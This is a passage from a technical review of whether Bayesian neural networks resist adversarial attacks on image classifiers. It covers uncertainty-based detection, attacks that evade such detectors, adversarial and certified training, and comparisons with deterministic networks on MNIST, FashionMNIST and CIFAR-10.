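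The result did not hold for photographs. On five classes of CIFAR-10, every method Louizos and Welling tested stayed overconfident under attack. They suspect that the larger number of pixel values makes adversarial examples harder to recognise, but they did not test this.

Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, compared FGSM with Gaussian noise on MNIST using four kinds of BNN, including Bayes-by-Backprop and Monte Carlo dropout. Entropy, mutual information and the share of sampled networks that disagreed with the majority all rose with the strength of the attack, and rose in much the same pattern with the standard deviation of the noise. The researchers concluded that BNNs treat both kinds of image as far from the training data.

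That resemblance may come partly from the strengths the team chose. The detailed comparison uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and an attack of radius 0.5, enough to erase the digit. Similar uncertainty on two badly damaged images is little evidence of how uncertainty responds to attacks that leave the digit readable. Other plots show uncertainty rising at smaller radii, but only for FGSM, and the team did not set a threshold or count false alarms.

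The same study shows that uncertainty can also stay low on noise. Rawat and colleagues fed the networks images made entirely of random pixels, with means and variances copied from MNIST. A network trained by probabilistic backpropagation, a form of moment propagation, was highly confident about these images, even though its uncertainty had risen fastest when the team added slight noise to real digits.

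In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), Feinman, Curtin and colleagues built a detector that combines the variance of dropout predictions with a density score. The density score measures how close an image's features lie to those of training images in the predicted class. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the density score catches images far from their predicted class, and the dropout score catches images in low-confidence regions where the density score fails. The detector reached an AUC of 0.9 or more in some cases. The test counted noisy images as harmless, so the detector had to distinguish attacks from noise.

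### Epistemic uncertainty as a detector

Total entropy also rises on ambiguous images that nobody has attacked. Smith and Gal showed this by blending pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels gives two overlaid digits, unlike anything in the training set. Blending the digits' compressed codes from an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and rebuild images) gives a plausible digit between the two classes. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend, while mutual information was high mainly for the overlaid digits. If adversarial examples lie away from natural images, mutual information should be the better detector.

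They also searched the autoencoder's latent space and found regions that produced meaningless images, which a dropout network classified with high confidence, including one as a "2". Combining several dropout networks, each trained from a different random start, removed some of these regions of high confidence.

The main test used photographs of cats and dogs. Smith and Gal retrained the end of a large residual network with dropout and ran each image through it 20 times. The harmless images included clean photographs and photographs with Gaussian noise. The table gives the AUC at a radius of 5/255, or about 0.02.

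| Attack | Entropy, dropout off | Entropy, dropout on | Mutual information, dropout on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| BIM (many steps) | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| MIM (many steps with momentum) | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 |

An AUC of 0.07 means the attacked images almost always had *lower* entropy than the harmless ones. Only mutual information was better than chance by a useful margin, and Smith and Gal took this as support for using epistemic uncertainty to detect attacks.

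Feng and colleagues found errors in the code that undermine that conclusion. The batch-normalisation layers stayed in training mode, and the clean, noisy and attacked images went through in separate batches, so the make-up of each batch could itself have helped to tell the groups apart. The code also clipped the noisy photographs' pixel values, which ran up to 255, to the range 0 to 1. This destroyed most of the picture and made the noisy images nearly identical. The double softmax also impaired the attack.

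The clipped images had very low epistemic uncertainty, so the network accepted them while refusing clean and attacked photographs. This raised the AUC for mutual information, because clipping made half of the disturbed images in the test easy to label as harmless. After the corrections, selective accuracy stayed flat or fell as the network refused more images, and epistemic uncertainty did no better than total uncertainty. Feng and colleagues do not give a corrected AUC, so the size of the error in the original figures is unknown.

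### Why an attack on the label can lower uncertainty

The low entropy in the cats-and-dogs test has an explanation that does not depend on the coding errors. An attack that aims only to make the answer wrong can also leave the BNN with lower entropy than before. Suppose a BNN gives the correct one of two classes an averaged probability of 0.95, so the entropy is 0.20. An attack that lowers the probability to 0.5 raises the entropy to its maximum of 0.69. If the attack continues until the probability is 0.01, the entropy falls to 0.06, and the wrong answer looks more trustworthy than the right one did.

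A single step of FGSM often leaves the image near the middle of this path, where uncertainty is high, while PGD continues further along it. This probably explains much of the difference between the early studies and the later ones. Gaussian noise is not directed towards a wrong class, though it can still produce confident errors by chance.

The effect also limits epistemic uncertainty. Smith and Gal point out that mutual information, which measures epistemic uncertainty, can never exceed the total entropy, because the total is the sum of mutual information and a term that cannot be negative. When the averaged prediction gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99, nearly all the sampled networks must agree on that class, so they disagree very little.

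With ten classes the outcome is less certain. An untargeted attack could reduce the probability of the correct class to zero and leave the other nine at one ninth each, with an entropy of 2.20. Experiments are needed to show whether the probability gathers on one wrong class or spreads over several. A targeted attack succeeds fully only when the chosen class has all the probability, which means zero entropy.

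### Attackers who know about the detector

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors, including both scores from Feinman and colleagues. Its attack searches for the smallest change to an input, measured by Euclidean distance, that makes the network choose a given wrong class. The attack sets no fixed limit on the size of this change, so a detector is more successful the larger the change it forces the attacker to make.

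Dropout uncertainty detected most adversarial images from attacks that did not take it into account. On MNIST, it detected 96% of the images from FGSM and another early attack, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of natural images. Against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, it detected 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. The density score failed on CIFAR-10 at this stage because four out of five adversarial images scored as more typical of their class than the originals did.

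Carlini and Wagner then attacked the classifier and the dropout detector together. They first added the uncertainty to the attacker's loss, but the detector still caught 60% of the images because the uncertainty score depends on probabilities, whose size varies too widely for their search to balance against the rest of the loss. They then removed the uncertainty term, sampled several fixed networks from the dropout distribution and searched for one image that all of them would assign to the wrong class. If the sampled networks agree, the variance of their outputs is small and the detector does not flag the image. This second attack succeeded 98% of the time.

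Evading the dropout detector required larger changes to the images. The average distance on MNIST rose from 2.05 to 3.68, at which point people can begin to notice the change. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold to 1.1, or roughly 0.02 per colour value, which a user still could not see. Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only detector of the ten that they had not completely broken, and at the time they considered randomisation the most promising direction for research.

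An attacker did not need to know the exact network either. On MNIST, images computed on a second dropout network trained on different data fooled the first network 90% of the time. Increasing the average distance to 4.23 raised the rate to 98%.

Work on Gaussian processes took a similar course. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, reported that even simple thresholds on uncertainty rejected adversarial examples in many settings. A year later, the same four researchers reported less optimistic results in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (Grosse, Smith and colleagues, 2018). They used a Gaussian process classifier as a stand-in for a BNN because its uncertainty changes smoothly with the input, which suits gradient-based attacks. They found that confidence and uncertainty can both look normal when the answer is wrong. A crude posterior over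 weights cannot explain this result, because a Gaussian process classifier does not use one, although it still requires some approximation.

The same doubt applies to the output variance of eVI. The variance rose under attack in tests by Dera and colleagues, but those attacks were designed only to change the predicted label, not to keep the variance low.

### The benchmark with four kinds of inference

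Feng and colleagues ran the widest test, using the networks and radii from their accuracy benchmark. Half the images in each test set were clean and half were disturbed. The Gaussian noise had a standard deviation equal to the attack radius, which was 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on FashionMNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They used total entropy to decide which images to refuse because they had found no advantage in using the epistemic part.

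They also designed an attack called PGD+. It uses 40 steps to make the prediction wrong and then 40 more to lower the entropy, staying within the same radius of the original image. The second stage does not need the true label. The table gives the average selective accuracy for the four-layer CNN on the first two image sets and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Images and inference | Gaussian noise | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
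|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 100.0 | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| MNIST, dropout | 100.0 | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| MNIST, BBB | 100.0 | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 |
| MNIST, FSVI | 98.8 | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 98.8 | 76.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 |
| FashionMNIST, dropout | 99.1 | 75.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 |
| FashionMNIST, BBB | 98.9 | 62.0 | 30.7 | 24.9 |
| FashionMNIST, FSVI | 97.9 | 69.6 | 30.9 | 24.2 |
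| CIFAR-10, dropout | 99.4 | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-10, BBB | 99.4 | 82.4 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| CIFAR-10, FSVI | 99.0 | 85.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

The high scores in the noise column mainly reflect accuracy rather than useful uncertainty. If the networks had misclassified every noisy image, even perfect detection would have scored only about 85. The dropout network's 99.4 on CIFAR-10 matches its score on clean images alone to one decimal, so it must have classified most of the noisy images correctly. Its entropy did help with ordinary mistakes, since it got only about 94% of clean images right when it had to classify them all. The noise was too mild to test whether entropy gives warning when noise causes many errors.

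In the same experiments, Feng and colleagues also averaged the negative log-probability of the correct class over the accepted images, with less reassuring results. For ResNet-18 with dropout on MNIST, noise raised this average from 0.00 to 2.34, higher than the 1.60 under FGSM. Guessing equally among ten classes gives 2.30, and half of these images were clean. An average this high is very unlikely unless the network made confident errors on noisy digits and the entropy limit did not reject them. The four-layer CNN with dropout did not have this problem at the same noise level.

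Entropy gives some warning of FGSM attacks. The baseline for these scores is different because FGSM leaves many images correctly classified. The dropout network on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 94.1% of clean images and 26.5% of attacked ones, so refusing images at random would score about 60. Refusing them by entropy scored 77.0, well above that baseline.

PGD reverses the result. It leaves almost no attacked image correctly classified, so random refusal would score close to 50. All but one of the networks scored lower, because they refused clean images first and kept the attacked ones. PGD is designed only to change the label, so these scores confirm on ten-class data that the probability tends to concentrate on one wrong class. Adding the entropy stage made little difference on CIFAR-10, where plain PGD had already brought the scores close to the minimum. It had a larger effect on MNIST,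 where FSVI's score fell from 38.8 to 17.5.

HMC on MNIST is the exception, at 63.2 under PGD and 60.2 under PGD+. Its accuracy on attacked images was below 1%, so the entropy gave a partial but real warning. Feng and colleagues expected the method closest to the true posterior to do best. However, if this is the HMC network trained on only 10,000 images, some of its lead may come from the smaller training set, since less data should mean more epistemic uncertainty with any inference method. On FashionMNIST, HMC again did best but scored below 50.

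These tests do not include a deterministic CNN, whose entropy could also be used to decide when to refuse a prediction. They therefore show that Bayesian uncertainty fails under attack, but not whether it fails less badly than a deterministic CNN's uncertainty.

### Images from a different data set

BNNs are often used to recognise images that belong to none of the training classes. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding FashionMNIST clothing to MNIST digits, MNIST digits to FashionMNIST, and photographs of house numbers to CIFAR-10. Any class the network assigns to an added image is wrong, so it should reject all of these images.

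Without an attack, this worked well. All four methods scored about 84 on MNIST, almost the maximum, and between 75 and 81 on the other two data sets. Feng and colleagues then changed only the foreign images, within the usual radii, to lower their entropy. Under PGD, the three approximate methods scored between 15 and 21 on every data set. HMC again did best, with 47 on MNIST and 45 on FashionMNIST, but this is slightly worse than refusing images at random. On CIFAR-10, all three networks scored about 15.3, the lowest possible score, because they refused nearly every CIFAR-10 photograph before refusing any house-number images.

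## Training Bayesian networks on adversarial examples

The networks that failed in the re-tests had not been trained on adversarial examples. Such training makes deterministic CNNs more robust. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 50% accuracy under white-box PGD at 8/255, a radius at which ordinary CNNs and BNNs keep about 5%. BNNs can also be trained this way, but it remains unclear whether a distribution over weights adds any robustness when both kinds of network are adversarially trained.

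### A minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations

Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights with the lowest loss on the worst version of each image within the radius:

$$\min_w \sum_i \max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x_i+\eta_i,\,y_i;\,w).$$

The inner maximization represents the attacker, and the trainer usually approximates it with a few steps of PGD. For the outer minimization, the trainer takes an ordinary training step on the attacked images, then computes new attacks because the old ones lose their effect as the weights change. With seven steps of PGD, each update takes about eight times as much computation as an ordinary one.

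In variational inference (VI), the attack goes into the likelihood term, and the KL term stays as it was:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}\Big[\sum_i \min_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\log p(y_i\mid x_i+\eta_i,w)\Big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\theta(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

Here each sampled network faces an attack computed on it alone. Computing one attack on all the sampled networks together would be a milder test. In the earlier example of a two-pixel image, one function adds five times the difference between the pixels to their average, and the other subtracts it. An attack of radius 0.1 can change the difference by 0.2, which lowers either score from 1 to 0, but no single attack of that size can lower the average of the two scores below 0.9. Training on separate attacks therefore pushes the factor of five towards zero in both functions, while training on a shared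 attack against the average score does not, because the difference terms cancel in the average.

### Whether the result is still a posterior

Feng and colleagues argue that adversarially training a BNN is not Bayesian inference. Maximising the usual VI objective brings $q_\theta$ as close as possible to the posterior, but the derivation assumes fixed training data, and attacked images change with the weights. The maximum of the altered objective is therefore no longer the best available approximation to the original model's posterior.

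The natural reply is that it approximates the posterior of a different model. Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, take this view. They replace the usual likelihood with a "robust likelihood" that mixes the probability of the correct label on the clean image with its lowest probability anywhere within the radius:

$$p(y\mid x,w)=\lambda\,\sigma_y\big(f_w(x)\big)+(1-\lambda)\min_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\sigma_y\big(f_w(x+\eta)\big).$$

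The function $\sigma_y$ is the softmax probability of label $y$, and $\lambda$ is 0.25 in the main experiments. Bayes' rule then applies as usual, so the method works with both HMC and VI.

The minimum is taken separately for each label, so the values don't add up to one, even though Wicker and colleagues call this a well-defined probability. Suppose an image has two possible labels and the probability of the first ranges from 0.6 to 0.9 within the radius. The lowest probability is then 0.6 for the first label and 0.1 for the second, which leaves 0.3 unassigned. One could assign the remainder to an extra outcome, "no stable label", that never occurs in the training data. The probabilities would then add up to one, but the model would no longer describe how people label images.

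*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* instead assumes that each label comes from an unobserved corrupted image $x'$, which an "adversarial channel" $p(x'\mid x,w)$ produces from the clean image $x$. The likelihood is the average of $p(y\mid x',w)$ over that channel. Standard adversarial training is a limiting case in which the channel always returns the worst-case image, the prior is flat and a single best setting of the weights replaces the posterior. But the worst-case image depends on the true label, so the label probabilities again need not add up to one in this limit. A channel that attacks the network's predicted label would avoid this problem.

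The same work proves that an earlier method has no posterior at all. In *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (2018), Ye and Zhu alternate between two sampling steps. One draws weights given the attacked data $\tilde{\mathcal D}$, and the other draws attacked data given the weights:

$$p(w\mid\tilde{\mathcal D})\propto e^{-L(\tilde{\mathcal D};w)}\,p(w),\qquad p(\tilde{\mathcal D}\mid w)\propto e^{+L(\tilde{\mathcal D};w)-\alpha c(\tilde{\mathcal D})}.$$

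The loss $L$ has opposite signs in the two formulas because training favors low loss and the attack favors high loss, and $c$ is the penalty for changing the images. Any joint distribution that agrees with the first formula has the form $e^{-L}\,p(w)\,g(\tilde{\mathcal D})$, where $g$ does not depend on $w$. The second formula would require $g$ to be proportional to $e^{2L-\alpha c}$, which does depend on $w$. No joint distribution satisfies both formulas, so the sampler cannot converge to a valid posterior.

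A method can fail this test and still produce a robust classifier. The dispute matters more for uncertainty estimates, because the spread of the sampled weights has its usual meaning only if they come from an interpretable posterior. Feng and colleagues also criticize earlier work on adversarially trained BNNs for measuring accuracy under attack but ignoring attacks on the uncertainty estimates.

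### The claimed gain of Adv-BNN

Liu, Li and colleagues made the best-known claim that a weight distribution improves adversarial training. Their method, *Adv-BNN*, trains a variational BNN with Gaussian weights on adversarial examples, and they expected the randomness of the weights to help. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG network, under PGD at a radius of 0.035 (slightly above 8/255), they reported accuracy 14 percentage points higher than that of a deterministic network with standard adversarial training. Adversarial training alone therefore could not explain the difference.

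A weak attack could make the BNN look more robust than it is. In a 2019 comment on the paper, Roland Zimmermann re-tested the method with gradients averaged over random draws of the weights. Liu and colleagues had already adapted PGD to the random weights, but the robustness fell markedly under Zimmermann's attack. He found no strong evidence that the adversarially trained BNN was more robust than its deterministic counterpart, so the 14-point gain is not established. Even his attack may have been too weak, because averaging loss gradients is less effective than attacking the averaged prediction. Feng and colleagues add that any remaining robustness may have come entirely from the adversarial training.

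Feng and colleagues also report that Uchendu and colleagues trained BNNs on iteratively generated adversarial examples and saw only small improvements in robustness.

Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022) suspected that training in earlier methods had removed the benefit of averaging sampled networks. In *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk for a Robust Adversarial Defense*, they argue that direct adversarial training can make the approximation collapse onto one of the posterior's many peaks, so that the sampled networks have nearly the same weaknesses and averaging them adds little.

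Their method keeps the sampled networks different from one another and adds a second objective based on information gain, which measures how much an example reduces uncertainty about the model's weights. Training reduces the difference between the information gained from a clean image and from its attacked version. They reason that a robust model should learn from the content of the image and ignore the perturbation. They prove that as this difference shrinks, the expected loss under attack approaches the ordinary loss. Under PGD at 0.035, they report accuracy up to 20 points higher than standard adversarial training and *Adv-BNN* on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, a similar set of photographs.

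A gain of that size would be important if further tests confirmed it. But *Adv-BNN* claimed a large gain at the same radius that disappeared in a re-test, and Feng and colleagues discuss the newer method without testing it. The idea of collapse is plausible, but keeping the networks different also makes the averaged model harder to attack with a few noisy gradients. Separating these two effects would require an attack on the averaged prediction with many samples per step.

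### Training with guaranteed bounds

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Wicker and colleagues instead calculate a lower bound, called certified accuracy, and no attack within the radius can reduce accuracy below it.

Their main tool is interval bound propagation (IBP). It starts with the range of values that each pixel can take within the radius and calculates a range for every unit in the next layer. If $\mu$ contains the midpoints of the ranges and $r$ their half-widths, a layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ gives

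$$\mu' = W\mu+b,\qquad r' = |W|\,r.$$

For example, a unit might compute $2u-v$, where $u$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $v$ between 0.2 and 0.4. Its midpoint is 0.7 and its half-width is $2\times0.1+0.1=0.3$, so its value must lie between 0.4 and 1.0. If the activation function is increasing, as ReLU is, the method applies it to both ends of the range. At the last layer, the method takes the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible scores for the others, then applies softmax to get a guaranteed minimum for the probability of the correct class.

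The bounds are safe but often loose, because each range ignores how the units vary together. If two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 1.0, their difference is zero, but IBP gives it a range of −0.6 to 0.6. A network may therefore be robust even when IBP cannot prove it.

During training, the guaranteed minimum replaces the true minimum in the robust likelihood. The bound is differentiable, so the trainer can use ordinary gradients to find weights that are accurate and easy to certify. At test time, Wicker and colleagues compute bounds for each sampled network and average them. If the averaged lower bound for the correct class exceeds the averaged upper bound for every other class, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction. This guarantee is exact for a fixed set of sampled networks, but holds only with a certain probability if the BNN draws new weights for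 every image.

The best network had a certified accuracy of about 75% on MNIST at a radius of 0.1. Certified accuracy reached 73% on FashionMNIST at the same radius, and 50% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1/255. The MNIST radius is a third of the usual one. The CIFAR-10 radius is an eighth of the usual one and allows each colour value to change by only one brightness step out of 255. The networks were also small. Those for MNIST and FashionMNIST had a single hidden layer of 512 units, and the CIFAR-10 network had two convolutional layers and an accuracy of only about 60% on clean images.

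The training method strongly affected how much robustness the bounds could certify. When Wicker and colleagues trained MNIST networks on PGD attacks, the networks kept about 80% accuracy under PGD but had a certified accuracy of zero. Their true robust accuracy lies somewhere between the two. Training with interval bound propagation (IBP) instead gave similar accuracy under PGD, and most of it could be certified. On 100 CIFAR-10 test images, IBP training roughly doubled the average certified radius, even though the team used a different certification method for this test to avoid favouring IBP-trained networks.

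These results do not show that making a network Bayesian improves its robustness. The study did not train a deterministic network with the same bounds, and Wicker and colleagues describe the 50% on CIFAR-10 as comparable to the best results for deterministic networks. The highest certified accuracies came from SWAG, which is based on ordinary training. Certified accuracy also depends on the settings. For Bayes-by-Backprop (BBB) on MNIST, lowering $\lambda$ from 0.75 to 0.25 raised it by about 50 points.

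### The disputed attack figures in the same study

Wicker and colleagues also measured accuracy under PGD, but these figures are less reliable because Feng and colleagues found the double softmax and the averaged loss gradients in this attack code too. After fixing these errors, Feng and colleagues reported an accuracy of about 6% for an HMC network on FashionMNIST at a radius of 0.1, down from the original 40%.

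This criticism does not affect the certified accuracies, because they do not depend on any attack. A network with a valid certified accuracy of 73% cannot fall to 6% at the same radius, so the disputed HMC network was probably trained with the ordinary likelihood, for which the certified accuracy was zero. Its 6% is also close to the 6.7% that Feng and colleagues measured for their HMC network, which had no adversarial training. The correction removes an apparent advantage of standard HMC but does not change the case for certified training.

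The study's claim that IBP improves uncertainty needs qualification. The team tested its MNIST networks on FashionMNIST clothing and its CIFAR-10 networks on house numbers. Training with IBP raised the entropy on these unfamiliar images. The CIFAR-10 networks tended to be more confident about house numbers than about CIFAR-10 photographs, and IBP usually corrected this. But the paper's formula averages the entropies of the individual networks, so it leaves out disagreement between them. A deterministic network that gave less confident probabilities could show the same rise.

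### A distribution over attacks

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* varies the attacks used in training but keeps the same kind of model. Its image classifiers are all variational BNNs with two convolutional layers, trained on MNIST. The exact VI objective contains the logarithm of an average over corrupted images, which is hard to estimate without bias. The networks are therefore trained on a lower bound instead. Moving the logarithm inside the average gives this bound, which ordinary stochastic gradients can maximise.

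The table shows results when the attacker may change the image by a Euclidean distance of up to 2. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and a distance of 2 spread evenly over all 784 pixels changes each one by about 0.07, so these results are not comparable with those at a per-pixel radius of 0.3. The last column gives the average negative log-probability of the correct class under PGD, where lower is better.

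| Training of the BNN | Clean (%) | One-step PGD (%) | 50-step PGD (%) | Loss under 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 96 | 32 | 6 | 16.3 |
| Clean images and one-step attacks | 87 | 44 | 14 | 14.9 |
| The same with noise added to the attacks | 96 | 81 | 67 | 3.6 |
| Clean images and a mixture of attacks | 97 | 86 | 70 | 2.9 |
| Clean images and attacks from a trained network | 96 | 81 | 60 | 4.6 |

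Adding Gaussian noise to the training attacks raised accuracy under 50-step PGD by 53 points. The paper attributes this gain to modelling uncertainty about the attacker. But both networks have a distribution over their weights, so the gain comes from varying the attacks and does not measure the value of a posterior. The comparison also favours the new method. The baseline for standard adversarial training uses one-step attacks, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained against many-step PGD. The baseline's accuracy on clean digits is also nine points lower than that of the undefended network, which suggests that its training went badly.

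Under 50-step PGD, even the best of these BNNs has a loss of 2.9, although it classifies 70% of the digits correctly. Giving all ten digits equal probability would result in a lower loss, 2.30. The network must therefore assign very high probability to many wrong answers, so adversarial training has restored much of the accuracy without making the probabilities reliable.

Results were somewhat better for rejecting uncertain images. In a test that mixed MNIST digits with FashionMNIST clothing, the attacker raised the entropy of the digits while making the network misclassify them, and lowered the entropy of the clothing. The network then rejected the half of the images with the highest entropy. At every attack strength, the BNNs trained on a mixture of attacks or on attacks from a trained network were the most accurate on the remaining images. Feng and colleagues had asked for this kind of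 evaluation, but MNIST is an easy data set and the test did not include a deterministic CNN.

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* also tests a defence that leaves training unchanged. Given a suspicious image, the model identifies the training images an attacker could have altered to produce it, then averages its predictions for them. The better of two versions kept 81% accuracy under PGD, more than any network in the table, but scored only 89% on clean digits. The defence also needs the whole training set at prediction time, which makes it impractical for large problems.

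### Random noise without a posterior

If random weights help by making gradients harder to follow or by regularising the network, any suitable noise might also help. For comparison, *Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) adds Gaussian noise to the weights or activations of each layer and learns the strength of that noise during adversarial training.

When the noise is on the weights, the method differs from BBB mainly in lacking a KL term that ties the distribution to a prior. With a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, Rakin and colleagues reported accuracy 6.8 points higher under attack than with standard adversarial training, and 1.1 points higher on clean images. The gain is smaller than the one *Adv-BNN* claimed, but the networks differ, and the same doubt about attacks on random models applies to both methods. The comparison does show that researchers can report such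 a gain without a posterior.

In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) ask whether the covariance of the noise affects robustness. They trained a small CNN on FashionMNIST, attacked its training images and recorded how the activations of the second convolutional layer changed. They then added Gaussian noise with the same covariance as those changes to that layer, froze the layers up to that point and retrained the rest on clean images. The later layers therefore learned to tolerate variation in the directions in which attacks tend to change the activations.

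The table gives accuracy in percent at a radius of 0.16. The three kinds of noise have the same average variance. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adapts its step size.

| Attack | Full covariance | Separate variance per unit | Equal variance | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 33 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| PGD | 35 | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| Square (random search) | 75 | 71 | 59 | 6 |

Correlated noise was clearly better than independent noise against the strong gradient attacks. This is relevant to BBB, whose independent Gaussians cannot represent correlations between weights, although the noise here was applied to activations, not weights. The gradient attacks did more damage than random search, so the noise did not block them completely, but it may still have hindered them by partly masking the gradients.

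Preble and colleagues also measured the covariance using images with Gaussian noise instead of attacked images. The resulting networks resisted AutoPGD about as well as those built from attacks. Their accuracy was higher at a radius of 0.18 (33% compared with 25%) and slightly lower at small radii. Here, information from random noise did help against attacks, but only after retraining with strong noise inside the network. Strong internal noise worked best against gradient attacks, while weaker noise worked better against motion blur and reduced accuracy on clean images less.

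At the usual FashionMNIST radius of 0.1, standard adversarial training still kept more accuracy under PGD (74%) than the correlated noise did (57%). The adversarially trained network had no injected noise and no distribution over its weights.

### The deterministic standard on CIFAR-10

A new defence also has to compete with larger deterministic networks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in 2021, ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Feng and colleagues point out that of the defences proposed over nearly a decade, only adversarial training has remained effective at the usual radii, and its results make up this benchmark.

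Adversarially trained deterministic networks have become much more robust. An 18-layer residual network with ordinary adversarial training keeps about 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached about 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using a far larger deterministic network and generated training images. This 27-point gain is nearly twice the one *Adv-BNN* originally claimed, and it required no distribution over weights.

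The absence of BNNs from the top of the leaderboard is not itself evidence against them. RobustBench accepts only classifiers that give the same output each time, since AutoAttack's standard version is unreliable against randomized ones. This excludes a BNN that draws new weights for each prediction, although one with a fixed set of weight samples would qualify. The 50% certified accuracy reported by Wicker and colleagues cannot be ranked against the leaderboard figures, because it is a proven minimum at an eighth of the radius, whereas AutoAttack gives an upper limit.
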